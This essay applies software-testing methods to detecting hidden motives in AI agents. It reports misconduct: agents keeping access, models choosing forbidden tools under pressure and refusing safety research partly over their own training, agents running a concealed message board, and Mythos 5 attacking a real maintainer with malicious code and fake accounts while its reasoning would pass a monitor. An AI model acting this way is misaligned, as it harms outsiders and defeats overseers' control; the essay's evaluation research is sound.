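The guide calls this pattern the *interaction rule*: most failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. If no fault in a program takes more than t factors to trigger, testing all t-way combinations is as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes 4-way to 6-way testing as "effectively exhaustive", though only "within reason" and with no guarantee of finding every defect.

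In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 295,624 test suites for eight open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

The interaction rule may not hold for motives. The percentages describe only failures that someone found and documented. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software faults, only 109 had reports detailed enough to show how many conditions were involved. People are also less likely to notice faults that need a rare coincidence. The 2010 guide acknowledges that as developers remove failures, the remaining ones may require more variables to interact. AI developers likewise train away the bad behaviour they find, so the bad behaviour that remains may have more complicated triggers.

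Kuhn and colleagues added in 2004 that testers can never know in advance how many conditions they need to combine, and that the approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent's work is a sequence of events. It may matter whether the administrator's rights expire before or after the agent learns of its replacement, but the table of five features does not record the order.

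The tentative explanation for the rule doesn't carry over to neural networks either. The guide suggests that programs may have few complex failures because they have few complex branches. Of 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 94% at most two. A neural network has no such set of branches, so *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a method for testing neural networks, describes the predominance of simple interactions as an assumption of combinatorial testing.

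Nobody has published a comparable table for bad motives in AI systems. Some triggers are evidently simple. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, blocking the official procedure alone made models take the forbidden shortcut much more often. But a test suite that finds simple triggers provides little evidence about how many complicated ones remain.

### Coverage-driven verification

Developers of self-driving cars must handle far more than five features. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, point out that letting a car drive until it has met everything is not a feasible way to gather enough evidence. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation and keep count of what they have simulated. The simplest count is the number of known scenarios that the car has met. *The Need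 for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that many different situations can occur within one such scenario. Developers can fill the gaps they find with artificial scenarios. Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026), in *Scenario Coverage*, show a street scene that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, generated from a written description for this purpose.

*Coverage-driven verification* turns the counting into a routine. It became standard for testing computer chips before car developers adopted it. Yoav Hollander, who helped originate the method, is the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which helps developers verify autonomous systems. His *Spec bugs* (2025) describes how the method works for cars. Engineers list *risk dimensions*, such as the weather, the type of road, the behaviour of other drivers and equipment faults. Software then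 generates huge numbers of simulated drives that mix the values at random, and automatic checks look for collisions and warning signs such as near-collisions. The engineers study which areas have had too few runs and which produce trouble, change the dimensions and their weights, and start again. Hollander says verification is never complete, and the aim is to reduce risk as much as possible each week with the staff and computers available.

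Random mixing produces combinations that nobody would think to write down. Hollander's example is a Cruise self-driving car that hit a fire truck while the truck was running a red light on the wrong side of the road.

### The proposal to map alignment

In Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026), Hollander proposed using the same routine to train and test AI models. The suggested dimensions are the type of temptation (self-preservation, reputation or profit), the agent's role, what it knows, how severe the consequences are, which of the developer's principles is at issue, and any complicating factors. A *bucket* is a coverage cell, typically made by crossing two dimensions while the others vary at random.

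For each bucket, the map records the share of planned runs completed and how often the model failed. In Hollander's illustration, a research agent tempted by reputation fails in 5.2% of runs, with 95% of its planned runs completed. An agent that runs a company and is tempted by profit fails in 0.5%, with 23% completed. Someone who saw only the failure rates might think the second agent is safe, even though most of its planned runs haven't been done.

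A developer would first write a few training stories for each bucket, in which an AI system faces the temptation and acts well, and train the model on them. After testing every bucket, the developer would train further around the failures. The developer would next apply *long-horizon* reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at long tasks and could undo the earlier training. The developer would then test every bucket again, fix any failures, and decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

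Crossing two dimensions can also help distinguish one motive from another. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) describes a hypothetical medical AI system whose training cases were more severe whenever a doctor was present. The developers wanted it to be careful in severe cases, but it learned to be careful when a doctor was present. These two rules lead to different behaviour when a case is severe and no doctor is present, so a tester who varies severity and oversight separately will run that combination and see which rule the system follows. Similarly, the administrator agent's good conduct might come from respect for the rules or from the expectation that someone will read the log.

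Testers are meant to revise the map as they learn. If two dimensions interact strongly, testers test every combination of their values. They can split a value that proves too coarse, for example by dividing profit into short-term and long-term profit, and add a dimension they overlooked, such as coordination among several agents. After a failure, they rerun the scenario with many small changes to see how far the problem extends. Anyone with a hunch can add a dimension to a copy of the map, try it out and discard it if it yields nothing.

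Hollander wants the same map to guide both training and testing so that the two stay consistent. This has a serious drawback if the tests are also meant to provide evidence about motives. A feature missing from the map would be missing from both the training stories and the test scenarios, so the model would be least prepared for the situations nobody tested. Good results in the mapped buckets might also reflect practice on similar stories more than a general disposition. A separate map, made by people who had not seen the first, would provide better evidence.

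One reader objected that such a map is largely unnecessary if the developer tries to give the model a good character, since experience does not make chief executives more ethical. Hollander replied that the tests show where the character training failed. A developer who relies on character also writes fewer explicit rules, which leaves more of the scenario space unmapped. This is a good answer for testing, whether or not character training is a good method.

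Hollander, Foretellix's founder, has different doubts. In a copy of the proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls it "a methodology import argument, not a result". One of his worries is *dimension explosion*. An AI system that runs a company might run a restaurant, a bank or almost anything else, and each business has its own strategies and temptations, so testers have no fixed list of dimensions to start from. Hollander suggests mapping each kind of business separately, sampling kinds of business at random, or organising the map by types of harm, but he calls dimension explosion "perhaps the hardest problem" and says it needs much more thought.

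The other worry is deception. Coverage works well against accidents, where a failure rate helps predict what will happen in use, but less well against an adversary, who can find the weakest point and exploit it every time. Hollander expects random, varied tests to catch a model that misbehaves wherever it does not expect to be checked. They would not catch a capable model that behaves well whenever it infers that someone has constructed the situation.

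When testers stop finding new problems despite continued effort, Foretellix lists three possible explanations, more than one of which may be true: the remaining risk is small, the tests are stuck in some way, or the model is adapting to them. A full coverage map doesn't distinguish between these. This is a severe limitation for motivational search, because a hidden wish for power is one of the things the search is supposed to find.

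### Scenario sets built from lists of features

Researchers have already built large sets of scenarios from explicit lists. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in the documents that specify how models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 pairs at random and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values. They also included two versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

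Even a set of this size contains only 2.7% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of values. Single values are covered very well, since each appears in about 90 pairs on average. The gaps are also not entirely random, because Zhang and colleagues discarded incomplete scenarios and those that the writing models had refused to produce. The refused scenarios often concerned sensitive topics, which a tester looking for dangerous motives would particularly want to cover.

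Zhang and colleagues then gave the scenarios to twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Disagreement helped to find faults in the documents. Five OpenAI models all failed a check against OpenAI's published rules in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least.

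The scenarios show which values a model puts first when it answers openly. They are less suited to finding a motive the model conceals, because the list came from values Claude expressed in ordinary use, most of which are good.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), the features shaped instructions for people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 225 *red teamers*, who try to provoke a model into breaking its rules. A program wrote each person's instructions by randomly choosing values for up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and in some cases a demographic group to target. This produced 8,360 dialogues.

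The random combinations made it possible to measure the interaction between race and gender, which a suite that varied them only one at a time could not have done. A statistical model that included this interaction explained the failures significantly better than one that treated race and gender as separate influences. In exploratory analysis, the AI model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although no single race or gender stood out for hate speech.

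The red teamers could keep only about five parameters in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues tested only certain combinations of race and gender so that each would have enough dialogues. Programs that generate scenarios can keep track of more parameters, but they still have to limit the combinations so that each has enough dialogues.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing motives. It gave models a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one for the same task, in 979 scenarios from cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system's copying or spreading itself). Each scenario had six versions, for a total of 5,874 tasks. Each version put the model under a different kind of pressure, such as a shortage of time, a threat to its survival or the prospect of more power. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most susceptible model, scored 79.0% for choosing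 the harmful tool under pressure.

A benchmark can have thousands of tasks and still never combine some pairs of features. Each task here applies only one kind of pressure, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a threat to the model's survival matters more when time is also short. The safe tool always returns an error, so the scenarios also never vary whether it works, a feature that mattered a great deal in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment.

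### Features that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on a list that people drew up before they knew what would trigger the failure. Hollander gives an example of an incomplete list from robotics. A delivery robot stopped and blocked a woman in a wheelchair who was trying to get onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous while doing nothing. Hollander calls such omissions *spec bugs*, failures of the stated requirements to capture what people want, and says they are obvious once found but impossible to list in advance.

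A feature omitted from the scenario space may look trivial. Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, for example changing a name that contained "force privilege escalation" to one about enabling direct log access, but kept the tools' functions and the explicit warnings about their consequences. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Few people listing the circumstances in which a model might misuse its access would think of the wording of a tool's name.

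The effect of leaving a feature off the tester's list depends on whether that feature stays fixed or varies across the scenarios. Suppose the administrator agent keeps its access only if nobody is watching, it is about to be replaced, and the tool that creates keys has an innocent name. The tester's list includes oversight and replacement but not tool names, and every tool in the scenarios has an alarming name. The tester could run all 1,024 combinations, report 100% coverage and have no chance of finding the motive. If the names had instead varied at random among four styles, only one of them innocent, the tester would almost certainly have run a scenario that met all three conditions. Of the 1,024 scenarios, 64 combine no oversight with replacement, and the chance that none of these has an innocent name is (3/4)^64, or about one in a hundred million.

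This is a strong argument for varying everything, listed or not, as coverage-driven verification tries to do. But scenario writers, including language models, can vary only what occurs to them. Zhang and colleagues used three models to write their scenarios because each tended to produce certain topics. Giving people more freedom doesn't solve the problem either. Weidinger and colleagues compared their dialogues with two earlier collections whose red teamers had more open-ended instructions, and found that the earlier dialogues clustered around different themes but did not range more widely.

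None of the three collections fully overlapped with real conversations that users had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, but only 1.3% of the STAR dialogues did. Some difference was expected, because STAR was designed to find social harms. Still, even with high coverage of its parameters, the developers would have learned little about the failures that users were reporting.

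Testers already have some idea of what to list, however. A wish for power should affect a system's behavior when it has something to gain and a chance of getting away with it, so access and oversight belong on any list. Other entries can come from past cases. Car developers search accident databases, and Hollander suggests reading antitrust cases and governance scandals when testing an AI system that will run a company. Monitoring a released model can also show which situations it meets. These sources improve the list, but they contain only situations that have already arisen or that a tester can imagine.

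Hollander's main answer to the objection is that each failure should add a dimension to the map, so that testers look for the whole family of similar failures instead of repairing one case. This has worked for chips and cars, and it is better than keeping a fixed list of dimensions. But it only works after someone notices a failure. A motive that shows in one rare combination may give no warning before it does serious harm, and testers have no reason to revise anything if a model behaves well in every scenario.

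A coverage map may not show even a failure that has already happened. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) discusses a hidden message board that AI agents at OpenAI had been running inside an internal software repository since early May 2026. In July, OpenAI deleted the board without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it by other means within days. Hollander proposes a new dimension for the ways agents can communicate with one another. But the board had gone unnoticed for months because nobody had built a check that could detect it. Without such a check, even if the tests had included scenarios with this kind of channel, the map would have shown those cells as covered and the testers would still have missed what the agents were doing.

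## Deciding whether a run reveals a bad motive

Once an agent has run through a scenario, someone has to decide whether it misbehaved. In software testing, this is the job of the test oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, describe the *oracle problem* as the difficulty of obtaining a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. A crash is easy to judge, because a program that crashes has failed whatever it was supposed to compute. The `expired` function is also easy to judge, because the company's rule gives the right answer for every day. But when a program returns what should be the shortest route between two towns on a large map, it is hard to check whether a shorter one exists.

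### One action, several explanations

The problem is worse when the question is about a motive. Suppose the administrator agent repairs the login service, and afterwards its own key is still on the list of keys that open the most powerful account. The agent may want to keep its access. It may have left a spare key because its instructions were to make sure nobody gets locked out again. Or it may have added the key for a test and forgotten about it. A simple program that compares the list before and after the job will always detect the key, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

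Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, since a reward-seeker would also remove its key if it expected a grader to check the list.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that none of them sabotaged safety research. But Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research tasks, and one concern they cited was their involvement in their own training. An open refusal is not sabotage, but a model might refuse such work because it has ethical concerns or because it doesn't want anyone to change it, and the refusal could look the same in both cases.

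People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a program has a single true oracle, because different engineers may have different oracles. A security officer might call any leftover key a violation, while the person who has to restore the service at night might call it a sensible precaution.

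### Judge models and rubrics

The usual oracle for an agent's behaviour is another language model, called a *judge model*. It reads the record of a run and applies a *rubric*, a written set of criteria or yes/no questions. It is cheap enough to use on thousands of runs, too many for people to read.

Mughal and Bilal argue that the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. They recommend asking what one would cite to defend the verdict. A judge may rely on a written specification, on criteria supplied by a person, or only on what it learned in training. They reviewed 83 studies, all of ordinary software, and in just over half of them the oracle used no specification. Azarm and colleagues gave their judge a definition of power-seeking, but it refers to actions beyond what the task requires, so if the task is vague, the judge has to decide for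 itself what was required.

The same review found that researchers most often evaluate an oracle by comparing it with a known oracle, and less often by checking whether it catches planted faults. For a judge model, the known oracle is usually a human reader. Agreement with human readers on ordinary runs is a sensible first check, but it provides less assurance once an automatic search looks for runs that the judge will flag.

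Suppose one run in 10,000 shows the behaviour, and the judge catches every such run but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In 100,000 runs it will flag about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. If the search then writes more prompts like those that led to flagged runs, it will mostly be imitating prompts that led to harmless runs. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated searches often exploit gaps in a rubric, especially when the behaviour is hard to bring out. The paper's first judge for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation.

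They repaired their rubrics by having a person label transcripts that the search had found and a language model revise the rubric wherever the judge had disagreed with the person. They repeated this until the judge and the person agreed consistently. The procedure probably corrects false alarms better than misses, since a search guided by the judge brings up few of the runs that the judge wrongly passes. It also depends on people being able to recognise the behaviour. They can recognise advice to harm oneself, but someone who reads that an agent left a key behind may have no better idea of the reason than the judge has.

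### Metamorphic testing

Software testers can find some faults even when they can't tell whether any single output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. The rule the outputs must satisfy is now called a *metamorphic relation*. For example, if all roads are two-way, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A, whatever that distance is.

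One of their examples is a faulty program for finding shortest routes. The program keeps an estimate of the distance to each town and repeatedly visits the nearest town it hasn't visited yet. From there, it should lower its other estimates wherever it has found a shorter way. Instead, it overwrites them even when the new way is longer. Take a map with three towns, on which the road from A to B is 2 km long, the road from B to C is 7 km, and the road from A to C is 5 km:

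- From A to C, the program starts with estimates of 2 for B and 5 for C. It visits B, replaces the 5 with 2 + 7 = 9, and returns 9.
- From C to A, it starts with estimates of 5 for A and 7 for B. A is the nearest town, so it returns 5.

The two answers differ, so at least one is wrong. On such a small map anyone can see that the right answer is 5, but a tester could make the same comparison on a map with a million towns.

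If the program gives the same distance in both directions, the tester learns less than if the distances differ, because a program that doubled every distance would also pass. The relation must also hold for a correct program, and one-way streets can make the two distances differ without any fault. Chen and colleagues started from tests that the program appeared to have passed and designed each new test with a particular fault in mind. A tester who suspects a bad motive behind good behaviour can likewise start from that behaviour and design new tests with the suspected motive in mind.

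### Changing one thing the motive would care about

To look for a motive, a tester can run the same scenario in two versions that differ in only one factor. The suspected motive should care about this factor, and the other explanations should not. For the administrator's leftover key, the predictions might be these:

| Change to the scenario | If the agent wants access | If it misread its instructions | If it forgot the key |
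|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will read the log | Keeps the key more often | No change | No change |
| The key opens only a machine that the company is about to scrap | Keeps the key less often | No change | No change |
| The instructions plainly forbid spare keys | Depends on the risk of discovery | Removes the key | May remove it, because the rule is a reminder |
| The job has twice as many steps | No change | No change | Keeps the key more often |

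A tester who suspects a wish for access should therefore vary the log or the value of the key. Forbidding spare keys is good practice but a poor test of the motive, because it could change the behaviour under all three explanations.

Each version needs many runs. Suppose the agent keeps its key in 2 of 20 runs when someone reads the log and in 6 of 20 when nobody does. If the log made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in four. If the counts were 10 of 100 and 30 of 100, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

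The tester also needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when only the wording of the prompt does. In a five-day project in 2026, a small group took seven prompts for tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), had a language model write 26 variations, and ran them on 14 models. The results were noisy. Changes of tone or framing did not reliably matter more than typos and formatting, and more capable models were not reliably steadier. The only change with a consistent effect was presenting a request as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy. Even so, almost every model's sycophancy score moved more when the wording changed than when the group repeated the original prompt, though this was less clear in the honesty and persuasion tests.

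These results come from very few prompts and only four runs per variation, so they can't establish how large the effect of wording usually is. But they justify adding a third version of the scenario that states the same facts in different words. If that version changes the behaviour as much as the unread log does, the tester has learned nothing about access.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

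Changing a factor can also change information that the tester meant to leave alone. Højmark and colleagues had this difficulty when measuring reward-seeking. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated the stated conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user. The researchers therefore trained beliefs about what the grader wants into copies of a model, using about 4,600 invented documents for each belief. Their experiment on broken promises developed from this solution.

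Højmark and colleagues first used documents to instill one belief at a time, for example that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python. A reward-seeker should then switch to that style, but a model that wants to please its users might switch too, if it infers that users like whatever the grader likes. The researchers call this *belief transfer*, and they found it in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the company's leadership. When the documents stated that EU law required a certain style, this version concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it adopted the style. It changed its style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment couldn't show whom it was trying to please.

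They solved this by instilling two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

The gap is positive if the model shifts towards the style it believes the grader prefers, negative if it shifts towards the style it believes users prefer, and near zero if neither belief affects its style. A wish to please users can no longer explain a shift towards the grader's preferred style.

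Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap was 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training. The explanation is plausible, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. It also means that the gap measures which of two authorities has more influence on a model, which may care about both.

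An independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so the models had probably learned something more general than the tricks.

The experiment on broken promises applied the same method to honesty. The two copies of the late o3 snapshot differed by 78 points in how often they broke their promise. The copies of an earlier snapshot from the same training run differed by only 16 points (40% and 24%). A scenario that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator produced the same pattern. Before it was given any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards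 finishing the task, so it may already have assumed something similar.

The method is better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the results were reliable. Models that could recall an instilled belief when asked didn't always use it in more complicated tasks. If a new model shows no gap, the model may not be seeking reward, or the documents may not have worked. The experiment also tests retrained copies rather than the original model, so its conclusions assume that the extra training changed only the intended beliefs.

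### Replaying the July incident

AISI used a similar comparison to investigate a real incident. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

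If Mythos 5 attacked because it misunderstood its situation, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of a model's earlier work. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection generated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

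After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple factual mistake therefore doesn't explain the attack well. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an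 AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, but say this is difficult to analyse. The replays varied what the model knew about its victim, but not how useful the attack was. A more direct test would keep the maintainer real and vary whether attacking helps to complete the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did something similar when they blocked the official procedure and saw more forbidden shortcuts, though with other models and tasks.

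The mismatch between answers and actions also depended on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model's answer is uncertain evidence of what it believed while it was working.

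AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which attacking an outsider was possible but out of scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. A judge that checked only for delivery would have cleared GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did not attack, in their reasoning they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier.

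An oracle that reads a model's reasoning can detect such differences, but invalid reasoning can also mislead the oracle. Mythos 5 took similar actions in a separate incident at Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged these actions, because the model's invalid reasoning would have appeared to justify them.

### From a changed factor to a motive

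A well-controlled comparison can establish that a factor affects what a model does in a particular kind of situation, without anyone having to trust the model's explanation of itself. But several motives may produce the same effect. If the administrator agent keeps its key more often when another agent is about to replace it, it may want to hold on to its position, or it may want to leave its successor a way in. The tester could separate these explanations by giving the successor its own key. An agent that only wanted to give its successor access would then have no reason to keep the old key.

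When the behaviour is the same in both versions, the factor may be irrelevant to the model, or the model may have overlooked it. Both versions may also lack something else the motive needs, such as a chance to escape notice. The attack rate didn't change in the replays, but they are still informative because Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 to check that it could draw the right conclusion from the edited summary.

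Even when it finds a large effect, Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that pleases its grader so that training will not alter its other goals. Both follow the grader while it has power over them, but the second has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect anything it cares about. To test for that, someone would have to convince the model that the grader had lost this power.

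## Fuzzing: searching for scenarios automatically

Early fuzzers produced inputs at random. Most modern ones use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next, which lets them find faults that random inputs would almost never reach. Researchers have recently built similar tools for AI systems that search for scenarios instead of inputs. These tools find many failures, but so far most have been common or visible in a single answer. Finding a hidden motive is harder, because the model's behaviour may not change at all as the search gets closer to a scenario that reveals it.

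### From random characters to coverage feedback

Fuzzing got its name from an experiment at the University of Wisconsin, which Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990). One of them had noticed during a storm that stray characters on a noisy telephone line were crashing ordinary programs. They wrote a program that generated random characters, fed its output to the standard Unix utilities, and crashed between a quarter and a third of the utilities on every version of Unix they tried.

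Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. A program that reads images, for example, rejects nearly every random string immediately because it doesn't begin the way an image file does, so most of the code never runs. *Coverage-guided* fuzzers get past such checks by building on inputs that got a little further than the others. The best known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It inserts a few instructions at each branch of the program, so that every run leaves a record of the path it took. The loop looks like this:

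```
pool = a few starting inputs
repeat until time runs out:
    seed = pick one input from pool
    new_input = mutate(seed)           # make a small random change
    outcome, path = run(program, new_input)
    if outcome is a failure:
        report new_input
    if path includes code that no earlier run reached:
        add new_input to pool
```

The last two lines provide the feedback. Suppose a program crashes only if its input is the four letters FUZZ, and it checks them one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. Each letter is one byte, which has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes 256^4 attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start with four wrong bytes and change one at random. One change in 1,024 makes the first byte an F. The program then checks the second byte, which no earlier input had made it do, so the fuzzer keeps this input.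 If it always mutates the newest input it has kept, each of the four steps takes about 1,024 runs, for a total of roughly 4,100.

In 2014 Zalewski ran AFL on an image-reading program, starting from a file that contained only the word "hello". Within hours AFL had produced valid JPEG images, although he had given it no description of the format.

The method works only if the fuzzer can detect partial progress. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes takes the same path as one with none, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it and has to guess all four bytes at once. Some fuzzers avoid this by rewriting the program before testing it, so that it compares one byte at a time.

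### RoleFUZZER

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the fuzzing loop to language models that play a role. Each role has four principles that the model should follow, such as that a tutor should not hand over complete solutions. The input is a simulated user whose goal conflicts with one of the principles, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour.

The coverage map is a grid of 64 cells. Each cell combines one of four user goals (finding information, processing it, getting step-by-step guidance or creating content), one of four ways of pursuing that goal (being sociable, building shared understanding, directing the system or managing the conversation) and one of the four principles. The goals and approaches come from a classification based on 1,200 conversations between people and AI systems. A cell is covered once a conversation aimed at its principle contains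 a user message with its goal and approach.

A campaign tests one model in one role. It has eight rounds of 30 conversations, and each round goes as follows:

1. The *planner*, a language model, studies the grid and the results so far and writes the scenarios. At first it aims 40% of them at cells with few conversations, makes 45% by mutation, and bases 15% on starting material such as real chat logs. By the last round, the share of mutations has risen to 60%.
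2. The mutation step starts from the scenario with the worst result so far in its cell. It changes how intensely the user communicates or moves the user to a different situation, but keeps the principle and the kind of behaviour.
3. The *simulated user*, another language model, talks to the model under test for up to eight turns. It sees the replies but never the scores.
4. The *monitor* checks each user message before the model receives it, sends it back if it is out of character or off the scenario, and records which cell it belongs to.
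5. The *judge* rates every reply on each principle as adherence, partial violation or clear breach. These ratings go only to the planner.

Ghate and colleagues ran 15 campaigns, with three models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) in five roles. Every campaign covered at least 89% of the grid, and twelve covered more than 98%. When the planner wrote the same number of scenarios without the grid, coverage was between 39% and 69%. This comparison favours RoleFUZZER, because only the search with the grid was directed at its cells. Two measures that do not use the grid are better evidence. Ghate and colleagues sorted the conversations into 32 clusters by how similar the users' messages were. The search with the grid reached 27 clusters, compared with 19 without it, and exposed 26% more types of failure.

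Most of the gain in coverage came from having a list of cells, and less came from feedback. A version that picked its target cells at random also covered most of the grid, but more slowly. Where it passed 90% coverage, it needed 193 conversations on average, while the full method needed 116. Feedback reduced the number of conversations by about 40%, whereas in the FUZZ example it reduced the work by a factor of a million. It helped less here because the planner can target any cell directly and doesn't have to discover a route to it.

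The failures were also common. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B gave a complete solution or otherwise clearly breached academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations. As a villain in a game, the two open-weight models overrode the player's safety signals in about 60% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73%. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a role's weak points depend on which trained habit it conflicts with, such as helpfulness or caution. A search needs little guidance to find behaviour this frequent, so these results don't show how RoleFUZZER would perform if an agent misbehaved in one conversation out of 10,000.

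### Reaching more without finding more

A fuzzer that rewards coverage will increase coverage but may find about the same number of failures. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, which tested agents that store information between conversations. Such an agent can hold a correct record and still misuse it, for example when a differently worded question retrieves the wrong record or an outdated record ranks above its replacement.

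Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, changes either the question or the stored memory, never both at once, and compares the agent's behaviour before and after. If it has deleted a record, for example, the agent should stop using it. Each comparison is therefore a metamorphic test. Meng and colleagues gave several search methods 8,000 runs each on four memory systems. The table shows the share of stored memories that each search reached and the average number of distinct failures it found:

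| Memory system | Language model without feedback | Search guided by coverage alone | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 47%, 22.0 failures | 59%, 27.7 failures | 62%, 45.3 failures |
| A-Mem | 39%, 29.7 failures | 54%, 31.3 failures | 55%, 73.3 failures |
| Graphiti | 35%, 27.3 failures | 47%, 30.3 failures | 46%, 62.0 failures |
| MemOS | 45%, 26.0 failures | 65%, 30.0 failures | 67%, 53.7 failures |

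On A-Mem, coverage-guided search raised the share of memories reached from 39% to 54% but found fewer than two additional failures. U-Fuzz reached almost the same share and found more than twice as many. It also keeps questions that retrieve new combinations of familiar memories, and it prioritizes rewordings that greatly change the ranking of the results. Reaching a memory once shows that the agent can retrieve it, but many of the failures appeared only when the agent retrieved it under different conditions.

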